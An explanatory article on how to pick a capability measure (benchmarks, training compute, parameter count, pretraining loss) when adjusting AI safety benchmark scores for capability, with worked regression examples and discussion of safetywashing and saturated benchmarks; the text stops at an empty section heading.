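# Choosing a Capability Measure When Adjusting AI Safety Scores for Capability

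## What it means to adjust a safety score for capability

Researchers compare AI models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A capability benchmark measures how well a model performs a task. MMLU, for instance, is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. A safety benchmark measures a property connected with harm, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, relies on stereotypes or repeats common falsehoods. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) distinguishes safety benchmarks from ordinary ones by their purpose, which is to assess the potential to cause harm rather than proficiency at a task.

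Safety scores often vary with general capability. A larger model trained on more text often gets a higher safety score even if its developer did no safety work, and on some benchmarks it gets a lower one. Adjusting a safety score for capability means estimating the score expected of a model with the same general capability, subtracting that estimate from the model's actual score, and comparing models on the difference.

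Adjusting a safety score for capability requires a number that represents general capability, called the capability covariate. In statistics, a covariate is a variable that accompanies the one under study and that the analyst wants to hold fixed. The method doesn't specify which number to use, and the choice can determine which models appear safe.

### Why raw safety scores mislead

BBQ, a common test of social bias, shows how capability can affect a safety score. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model may answer John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the ranking by BBQ accuracy resembled the rankings on reasoning benchmarks more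 than those on other bias benchmarks. If a model is more accurate on BBQ than its predecessor, the improvement may therefore come mostly from better reading comprehension.

Low capability can also make a model look unsafe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained small language models further on narrow tasks. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered harmful requests mostly with single characters. Llama Guard, an automatic safety judge, marked many of these replies as unsafe, though nobody could have used them to do harm.

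The distortion sometimes favours the weaker model. GPT-5 can produce harmful material, such as help with weapon design, that GPT-2 cannot. A test of harmful output may then rank GPT-2 as safer only because it is less capable.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave the problem its usual name in this literature. They define safetywashing as presenting a capability improvement as a safety advance. The word is older than their paper and is modeled on "greenwashing". The Effective Altruism Forum post *beware safety washing* applies it more loosely, to AI companies whose safety efforts give false reassurance. Ren and colleagues made safetywashing measurable, and found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate closely with general capability and training compute.

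Ren and colleagues are not optimistic about statistical adjustment as a solution. Early research on image corruption proposed metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later papers gradually stopped using them. They would rather have benchmarks that capability barely affects. That seems right for new benchmarks, but it doesn't help with the scores that developers already publish, which are still worth adjusting.

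An analyst has to estimate the size and direction of the relationship between capability and safety from data, rather than assume that safety rises with capability and mark strong models down. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a set of human-rights scenarios, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 and lowered the harm average, where higher means safer, by 0.09. Two similar steps within the Gemini family added about 0.6 to capability and at most 0.11 to the harm average.

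### The regression line and the residual

The standard tool is linear regression. Plot each model as a point, with the capability covariate on the horizontal axis and the safety score on the vertical one. The regression line is the straight line that makes the squared vertical distances to the points add up to as little as possible. For model $i$ with covariate $c_i$ and safety score $s_i$, the predicted safety score is

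$$\hat{s}_i = a + b\,c_i, \qquad b = \frac{\sum_i (c_i-\bar{c})(s_i-\bar{s})}{\sum_i (c_i-\bar{c})^2}, \qquad a = \bar{s} - b\,\bar{c},$$

where $\bar{c}$ and $\bar{s}$ are averages over the models. The residual, or capability-adjusted score, is the actual score minus the predicted one:

$$e_i = s_i - (a + b\,c_i).$$

A residual of +3 means that the model scored three points higher than its capability predicts.

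An early example of this adjustment comes from image recognition. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) studied how well classifiers handle photographs that differ from the standard test set. In their example, one model drops from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on the new photographs, and another drops from 90% to 76%. The second model is still a point ahead on the new photographs, but it lost 14 points while the first lost only 5. So they fitted a line that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from standard accuracy, and called a model's distance above it "effective robustness".

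As in that work, adjusting safety scores requires choosing which models to fit the line to. Taori and colleagues used 78 standard models with no special robustness training, so that the line described ordinary progress. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) has separate lines for models trained on different image collections. If an analyst instead fits one line to every model in the comparison, the residuals add up to zero. Each residual then shows only how a model compares with the others, and it changes when a few models are added or dropped.

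A model can also have a good residual without being a good model. Classifiers with adversarial training, which is practice on deliberately altered images, had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on one video test. Yet among ResNet50 models, this training lowered accuracy on the same test by 8.5 points on average. It also lowered standard accuracy so much that the video test score predicted by the line was even lower than the actual score. Taori and colleagues therefore ask for a gain in the raw score as well as in the residual.

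Subtracting a prediction is also different from dividing by capability, and the two methods can give opposite results. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) measured the robustness of vision models as the ratio of robust to standard accuracy and found a correlation of +0.978 with the maturity of the training checkpoint. With residuals, the correlation was between −0.56 and −0.85. Later checkpoints were more robust, but by less than their standard accuracy predicted.

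### Five invented models

A small example shows how much the choice of covariate affects the adjusted score. Suppose five models, A to E, have scores on a safety benchmark and a capability benchmark, and their training compute is public. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Because it varies by factors of thousands, researchers usually take its base-10 logarithm, so an increase of one means ten times as much compute.

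| Model | Safety score | Benchmark score | Safety predicted from benchmark | Residual | Log10 compute | Safety predicted from compute | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 23 | 54.8 | −4.8 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 59 | +1 | 24 | 64.2 | −4.2 |
| C | 65 | 60 | 68 | −3 | 25 | 73.7 | −8.7 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 77 | +3 | 24 | 64.2 | +15.8 |
| E | 85 | 80 | 86 | −1 | 26 | 83.1 | +1.9 |

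The average safety score is 68 and the average benchmark score is 60. The slope is 900/1000 = 0.9, so the predicted safety score rises by 0.9 points for each extra benchmark point. The intercept is 68 − 0.9 × 60 = 14. Model E has a benchmark score of 80, so its predicted safety score is 14 + 0.9 × 80 = 86. Its actual safety score is 85, so its residual is −1.

With compute as the covariate, the slope is 49/5.2, or about 9.4 safety points for each tenfold increase in compute. The prediction for E is now 83.1, so its residual is +1.9.

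E has the best raw score of the five. Changing only the capability measure, from benchmarks to compute, moves E from fourth and slightly below expectation to second and above expectation.

Model D comes first under both adjustments, but its lead grows from +3 when adjusting for the benchmark to +15.8 when adjusting for compute. D reached a benchmark score of 70 with the same compute that took B only to 50, perhaps because its developer had better data or algorithms. Compute doesn't reflect that efficiency, so adjusting for it makes D look like a weak model that is exceptionally safe, while adjusting for the benchmark makes D look like a fairly strong model that is slightly safer than usual. The benchmark residual is more believable here as a measure of whether D's developer did anything for safety in particular.

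### Correlation and partial correlation

Researchers use residuals to compare models. To test whether a whole safety benchmark tracks capability, they use correlations, which range from −1 to +1. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to the models' ranks, so the size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect it. Models with equal scores each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy.

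In the example, the safety and benchmark scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.99. Their Spearman correlation is exactly 1 because both scores rank the models in the same order. Safety and log compute have a Pearson correlation of 0.75 and a Spearman correlation of 0.82, with B and D tied at rank 2.5 on compute. Ren and colleagues use Spearman throughout. Their capabilities correlation is the correlation, across models, between a safety benchmark and a capability score, and their compute correlation uses training compute instead of the capability score.

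Partial correlation answers a further question: do two scores still go together once the analyst has removed the part of each that a third variable predicts? For scores $x$ and $y$ and a covariate $c$, the formula in Penn State's *Multivariate Conditional Distribution and Partial Correlation* is

$$r_{xy\cdot c} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xc}^2)(1-r_{yc}^2)}}.$$

Regressing $x$ and $y$ separately on $c$ and correlating the two sets of residuals gives the same number. For the five models, with the benchmark score as the covariate, the safety residuals are 0, +1, −3, +3 and −1, and the log compute residuals are −0.2, +0.2, +0.6, −1.0 and +0.4. The products of the pairs add up to −5, and dividing by $\sqrt{20 \times 1.6}$ gives −0.88, whereas the ordinary correlation was +0.75. At a given benchmark score, more compute is associated with lower safety scores in this set, but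 the result depends heavily on model D, and five models are far too few to trust it.

The change is usually less dramatic. According to Penn State's guide to interpreting partial correlations, the covariate does not explain the relationship if the partial correlation is close to the ordinary one, but it may if the partial correlation is much closer to zero.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks. Its capability covariate is the average of standardized scores on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers rank the models on safety, the outcome of interest and capability, regress the safety and outcome ranks on the capability rank, and take the Spearman correlation of the residuals. After this adjustment, scores on AgentHarm, which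 tests whether an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks, still correlated at +0.72 with safety on a separate test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). General knowledge, at least as measured by MMLU and GPQA, does not account for this correlation.

Papers differ on whether to rank the residuals again before correlating them. Wang and colleagues do, while *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, takes a Pearson correlation of the unranked residuals. This is also the definition in SAS's *The CORR Procedure*, the manual of a widely used statistics package. The two versions can give somewhat different numbers.

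The number of models matters much more. Wang and colleagues first found a raw correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Many comparisons of safety scores use seven or fewer models, and adjusting for capability does not remove the uncertainty that comes from such a small sample.

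### What a good covariate needs

A capability covariate has to meet several requirements, and they do not always go together.

- It should track general capability, and not one narrow skill. Wang and colleagues point out that MMLU and GPQA test static knowledge and leave out planning and tool use, so their "adjusted" results hold only for that composite.
- It should be available for every model in the comparison. Ren and colleagues could obtain or estimate training compute for 21 of their 26 chat models. Any model without a value drops out, and closed models are the likeliest to go.
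- It should be accurate. Wang and colleagues reran both exams on all their models under one protocol instead of relying on figures from the developers. Error in the covariate generally leaves some capability behind in the residual.
- It should keep telling strong models apart. If the best models all score 95 on an exam, the line predicts the same safety score for all of them, and any real difference in their ability ends up in the residuals. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks from their analysis because the top model was hardly ahead of the median one.
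- It should not contain the safety property itself. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous model answers, produces a rating that some researchers read as capability, yet Ren and colleagues list it among alignment benchmarks. If voters reward honesty or care, adjusting for the rating subtracts some of what the analyst is looking for. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, give the general warning that adding a variable to a regression can take the estimate further from the effect one wants.

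Safety work may also improve safety by raising capability. Adjusting the score for capability then removes a real gain. This error is called overcontrol bias, and the online text *Bad Controls* covers it.

Analysts can use four kinds of capability measure: training inputs, such as compute or parameter count; a single test or rating, such as MMLU or an arena rating; one factor computed from many tests, such as the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models; or several variables together. The same researchers often use more than one kind. Ren and colleagues compute a first principal component for language models and also report training compute, but for vision models they use accuracy on ImageNet, a single image-recognition test. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) adjusts benchmark scores for release date and, for a subset of models, also for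 training compute.

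## Controlling for training compute, parameter count or pretraining loss

An analyst can use parameter count or training compute as the capability covariate, because bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Training compute increases with the number of parameters and the number of tokens, which are the words and word pieces of the training text. Pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text, is a related measure. It is a result of training rather than an input, but developers measure it before they train the model to answer questions or refuse requests.

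One advantage of controlling for parameter count or training compute is that developers set both before anyone runs a benchmark. If exam questions leak into the training text, a model's exam score goes up while its training compute stays the same. Prompt wording, answer format and grading mistakes don't affect compute either. This matters because safety and capability benchmarks often share a format, such as multiple choice, and part of the correlation between them may come from skill at that format.

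Adjusting for pretraining compute also helps avoid overcontrol, the error of adjusting away a real safety gain. Most safety training comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The adjustment therefore leaves the gain from safety training in the residual, even if that training also makes the model better at exams.

When a developer releases a larger model with a better safety score, controlling for compute is also a particularly good way to examine whether scale alone raised the score.

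### Estimating compute from parameters and tokens

Few developers publish the number of operations in a training run, so researchers usually estimate it with the formula

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Ren and colleagues use it wherever they lack a published compute figure. The 6 comes from counting operations per parameter per token:

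- In the forward pass, the network predicts the next token. It multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 operations.
- In the backward pass, the training program works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and addition that carries the error back to the previous layer, and in another that gives the parameter's own correction. That makes 4 more.

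The count leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. This part is a small share of the total for large models and ordinary text lengths.

Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens each. The estimates are

$$C_{70\text{B}} \approx 6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP},$$

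$$C_{8\text{B}} \approx 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

When token counts are equal, the compute ratio equals the parameter ratio, here 8.75. When token counts differ, parameters and compute can rank models differently. Falcon 40B has five times the parameters of Llama 3 8B but was trained on only about 1 trillion tokens. The table lists the estimates alongside the capability scores that Ren and colleagues computed for the chat versions of these models.

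| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Log10 compute | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 22.9 | −1.86 |
| Falcon 40B | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 23.4 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 23.9 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 24.8 | 4.58 |

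Llama 3 8B was trained with three times as much compute as Falcon 40B and is more capable. Compute puts the four models in the same order as the capability score, while parameter count swaps the middle two. An analyst who adjusted for parameter count would overestimate Falcon 40B's capability, expect too high a score from it on any safety test where scores rise with capability, and give it an unfairly low residual. These four models are only an illustration, but the same problem can arise with other models.

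The gap between parameter count and training compute has grown because developers now train small models on very large amounts of data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed compute budget. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. This extra training doesn't produce the best model for a given pretraining budget, but a small model is cheaper to run. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that frontier models exceed the Chinchilla ratio by up to 100 times.

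It is unclear which parameters to count in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many subnetworks and sends each token through only a few of them. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B has 141 billion parameters in total but uses about 39 billion for any one token. Depending on the count, it is either twice the size of Llama 3 70B or little more than half its size. Ren and colleagues give it a capability score of 4.85, slightly above Llama 3 70B's. The compute formula uses the active count, because only those parameters are used to process a given token. But the formula also needs the number of training tokens, which Mistral did not publish for Mixtral.

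Parameter count is a poor covariate for comparing models from different developers. It is useful within one model family, where every size had similar training, and it is easy to look up for open models. Kearns, for instance, adjusts for it when asking whether the common ability that benchmarks measure is anything more than model size.

### How closely compute tracks capability

Ren and colleagues provide the best evidence that compute can replace a capability score. They found a rank correlation of 96.5% between the two across base models, which have had only pretraining, so it hardly matters which one an analyst adjusts for. The two measures also gave similar results for chat models, where MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability and 79.8% with compute.

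This 2024 result on open models may not hold for the models people compare now, partly because the correlation between compute and capability depends on how much the models differ in scale. Suppose capability equals log compute plus a term for how efficiently the developer used it, and that the efficiency term has a standard deviation of 0.3 across models. If log compute has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2}$, or about 0.96. If log compute has a standard deviation of only 0.3, the correlation falls to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, even though efficiency varies just as much as before. Ren and colleagues' chat models range from half a billion to 141 billion parameters, whereas this year's leading models may be much closer in scale.

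Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied the efficiency term directly. They collected benchmark scores for 77 base models in 21 families, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, and summarised each model's scores by their first principal component. Within a family, this component rose in a nearly straight line with log compute ($R^2$ above 0.9). That held for families with unusual training too, such as the multilingual BLOOM and the code-trained StarCoder. Each family had its own line, however:

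$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f.$$

Here $S_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $C_m$ is its training compute, and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ are the slope and starting level of family $f$.

It follows that adjusting for compute leaves something behind. Suppose that a safety score depends on capability and on a part $u_m$ that reflects safety work: $s_m = a + bS_m + u_m$. Substituting the family's line gives

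$$s_m \approx a + b\,\theta_f \log C_m + b\,\nu_f + u_m.$$

An analyst who adjusts for compute wants to estimate $u_m$, but with a common slope the residual is $u_m$ plus $b$ times the family's efficiency advantage over the average family. A developer with better data therefore gets a better capability-adjusted safety score on any test that rises with capability, even if it did no safety work. This happened to model D among the five invented models. Within a single family, $\nu_f$ is constant and drops out, so compute works well there.

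### Better data, better algorithms and distillation

Efficiency differs between years as well as between developers. Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with many combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and the newer recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them suggests that a model built with the 2025 data and recipe would match a 2019-style model trained with about 44 times as much compute.

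The five invented models give a slope of 9.4 safety points per tenfold increase in compute, so a factor of 44 corresponds to about 15 points. An analyst who fitted a line to 2019-style models and then compared a 2025 model with it would find the newer model about 15 points safer than the line predicts for its compute. That entire difference would come from better text and better engineering.

Those training runs were tiny, and Llama 3 8B took about 70,000 times as much compute. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text. They also argue that new model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, which their experiment could not measure. The factor of 44 is therefore a rough guide at best, but its direction is hardly in doubt. This makes compute a much worse covariate for models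 from different years than for models released together.

Distillation breaks the link between compute and capability more abruptly. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning model R1, and used them to train smaller Qwen and Llama models that then did far better at mathematics. Even if each example were 10,000 tokens long, one pass through them with an 8-billion-parameter model would take

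$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That is about 0.05% of the compute that went into Llama 3 8B, so the student model's training compute is almost unchanged on a log scale. One could add the teacher's training compute, but a teacher can have many students, and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them.

### Post-training and reasoning effort

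Post-training follows pretraining and includes fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. Much of the progress at the frontier since 2024 has come from post-training. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers made little further headway in scaling up pretraining and instead applied large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing pretrained models, which gave OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 their gains in reasoning.

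The formula $6ND$ covers only pretraining. Adding the compute for reinforcement learning is difficult because developers seldom publish it, and there is no reason to think that an operation used for reinforcement learning adds as much capability as one used for pretraining. The gains from reinforcement learning also seem to vary by task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds an acceleration around the time when developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computation at answering time and long written reasoning. But it finds no acceleration in an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of setting. If so, no single correction would make compute a reliable measure of general capability.

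Reasoning effort is an even harder problem because it can change while the model stays the same. Many current models have a setting for how long they reason before answering, and a model on a high setting may solve problems it fails on a low one. Developers also sell versions that differ in reasoning effort. According to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview about GPT-5.5, the Pro version uses more computation per answer than the Thinking version, and is slower but more likely to be right.

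Reasoning effort can change safety scores too. A model with more time to think may notice that a request is harmful, or it may work out how to complete a harmful task. Its training compute is the same at every effort setting, so the regression line predicts the same safety score for each, and any difference between them goes into the residual. An analyst who adjusts for a capability test can mostly avoid this problem by running that test and the safety benchmark at the same effort. Input measures don't allow this, but an analyst could record the tokens or dollars spent per answer and add them as another variable. Researchers are starting to treat spending as part of the measurement. For example, a July 2026 survey in *Notes*, a series from the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers ways to compare agents whose performance changes with expenditure.

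Controlling for compute is reasonable if the question is whether a model is safer than its scale predicts, because compute leaves out post-training, where developers do their safety work. But post-training also teaches mathematics, coding and tool use. A compute residual mixes the effects of those skills with the effects of safety training, so it can't show that a model is safer than others of equal ability.

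### Missing and mistaken compute figures

Ren and colleagues had compute figures mostly for open chat models, whose developers had published parameter and token counts. Developers of the leading closed models usually publish neither, so outsiders have to guess from clues such as price, speed and the number of chips a company owns.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that this was far below outside estimates. At 9.4 points per tenfold increase in compute, an estimate three times too high raises the predicted safety score by 4.5 points and lowers the adjusted score (the residual) by the same amount. The disclosure gives only an upper limit, so using it as the compute figure would assign the same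 value to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and one trained with a tenth of that.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that frontier companies report more about themselves, including how they allocate their compute. That would help outsiders follow the pace of development, but a regression needs a training compute figure for each model, which a company-wide breakdown doesn't provide. Ruan and colleagues see the lack of compute figures for models such as GPT-4 as a reason to measure scale with benchmark scores, which anyone with access to a model can produce.

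### Pretraining loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems, because it measures what a training run achieved. To compute it, a researcher takes text that the model hasn't seen and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

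$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, the loss, is 0.77, and the perplexity is 2.15. The model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

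Pretraining loss reflects improvements in data and algorithms that training compute does not measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on later tasks despite having different numbers of parameters and training tokens, as long as they shared the same text collection, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and network design. Loss can also still distinguish strong models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

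In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist brought the measure to wide attention in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of text, and that developers should therefore compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. His proposal and the argument that followed were about pacing AI development, not adjusting safety scores, but much of the evidence bears on both.

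Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. By his figures, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than o3, about 0.876, but scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability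 but no upper bound.

This objection applies fully to safety scores. With pretraining loss as the covariate, GPT-4o and o3 get almost the same predicted safety score, and the 22-point capability gap between them ends up in the residuals. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advances by 16.6 points a year.

OpenAI's data show the same weakness. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 models OpenAI had measured on a held-out portion of its own code. Log-perplexity, another name for the loss, fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, barely differ on this measure. Loss is nearly useless as a covariate for OpenAI's models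 from those years, since a regression can't adjust for something that hardly varies. It may be more useful for the newer models.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure. They could change training to worsen a model's loss without making the model weaker, at almost no cost, according to a summary of his argument in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够*, from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026). Developers would have the same incentive if loss were used to adjust safety scores. On a benchmark where scores rise with capability, a worse loss lowers the predicted safety score and so improves the residual. Analysts should therefore be wary of loss figures reported by the developer of a model being compared.

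His third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models depart from what people intend. That is a serious worry about a limit, but it has little to do with statistical adjustment, which doesn't require anyone to hold back a model because of its loss.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured it on their own data and in their own units, so Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two curves. Different tokenizers make the comparison harder still, because a model that splits text into longer pieces makes fewer but harder predictions. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

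With open models, analysts can solve the comparison problem by measuring loss themselves. Ivanov did this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) for 19 reasoning models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss on text that appeared after every model's training data ended, which rules out contamination, and converted the results to a tokenizer-independent scale. Web text, code and a mixture of other material gave similar results. Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variance in the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But at a fixed loss, newer models still gained 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate of progress at the open frontier. The models span 18 months, so adjusting for loss alone would leave a capability difference of about 10 points between the oldest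 and newest models in the residuals.

For base models, loss on fresh text is probably the best of the three measures in this section. It takes little compute to measure, it reflects the quality of the data and the algorithms, and base models have had no post-training, whose effects it would miss. But most safety benchmarks test finished chat models and agents, and for those an analyst needs a measure taken after training is complete. For closed models, this is usually the only option, because developers rarely release the base models that outsiders would need to measure loss.

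## Controlling for one benchmark or an arena rating

The simplest capability measure for a finished model is its score on one benchmark, usually MMLU or GPQA. The main alternative is an arena rating, which summarises people's votes between answers from anonymous models.

### MMLU and GPQA

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and 14,079 of them form the test set. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, designed it to measure the knowledge that models pick up in pretraining. They estimated that experts in each subject would score 89.8%. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, the highest of the GPT-3 models they tested.

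GPQA is smaller and harder. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, also with four options each, so that a web search wouldn't be enough to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right after an average of more than half an hour online, and people with a PhD in the field, or working on one, got 65%. Developers usually report the Diamond subset, 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the test came out.

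One reason to use a single exam is that it costs less to run. If a model writes 10,000 tokens per answer, one pass through GPQA Diamond takes about 2 million tokens, or $80 at the $40 per million that Anthropic charges for output from Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists 275 million output tokens for the same model on the company's index of many tests, or about $11,000 at the same price.

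A single exam is also transparent, because anyone can read the questions and the answer key. The residual is easy to interpret as how much more or less safe a model is than others that answer science questions equally well. Developers publish MMLU or GPQA scores for most models, and an analyst who distrusts those scores can rerun the exam on every model with the same prompt and reasoning effort as the safety benchmark.

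### When the best models all score near the top

A benchmark stops separating models once they get nearly every question right. In late 2025, Google reported 91.9% on GPQA Diamond for Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI reported 92.4% for GPT-5.2. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the two scores differ by one question. GPT-5.2 missed about 15, so later models can improve on it by at most about 15 questions, and by fewer if the answer key is wrong for some of them.

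Chance makes this worse. If the 198 questions are a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, a score of 92% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{198}} \approx 0.019,$$

or 1.9 percentage points. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* still describes Diamond as a meaningful discriminator for state-of-the-art systems. That may be true of a set that includes smaller models, but it is hard to believe of the leading ones.

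MMLU has so many questions that chance hardly affects scores, with a standard error of about 0.25 points at 90%. Its answer key is less reliable. A 2024 re-check called MMLU-Redux estimated that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answered every question correctly might score only in the mid-90s. GPT-4 had already reached 86.4% in 2023.

The regression on the five invented models has a slope of 0.9 safety points per benchmark point. If two frontier models score 92 and 94 on a saturated exam, the regression predicts a safety difference of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points. But if they would be 15 points apart on a harder exam with the same content, their capability gap accounts for 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 points. The other 11.7 points end up in the residuals, where they look like the result of safety work.

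Fitting the line to frontier models alone doesn't help, because the slope then becomes very uncertain. Its standard error is inversely proportional to the spread of the benchmark scores. The scores of the five invented models have a standard deviation of 14 points. If the standard deviation were 1 point, with the same number of models, the slope's standard error would be 14 times as large.

Converting scores to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, stretches the top of the scale. A rise from 92% to 96%, which halves the error rate, then counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 68%. This is sensible, but it also magnifies chance errors, and no transformation can recover differences that the exam didn't measure.

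A harder exam can instead fail to distinguish weaker models. When MMLU was new, GPT-3 models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, all close to random guessing. An analyst who adjusted for MMLU then would have treated the three as about equally capable. There may be no single exam of the right difficulty for comparing both old and new models.

### Leaked questions, test conditions and narrow content

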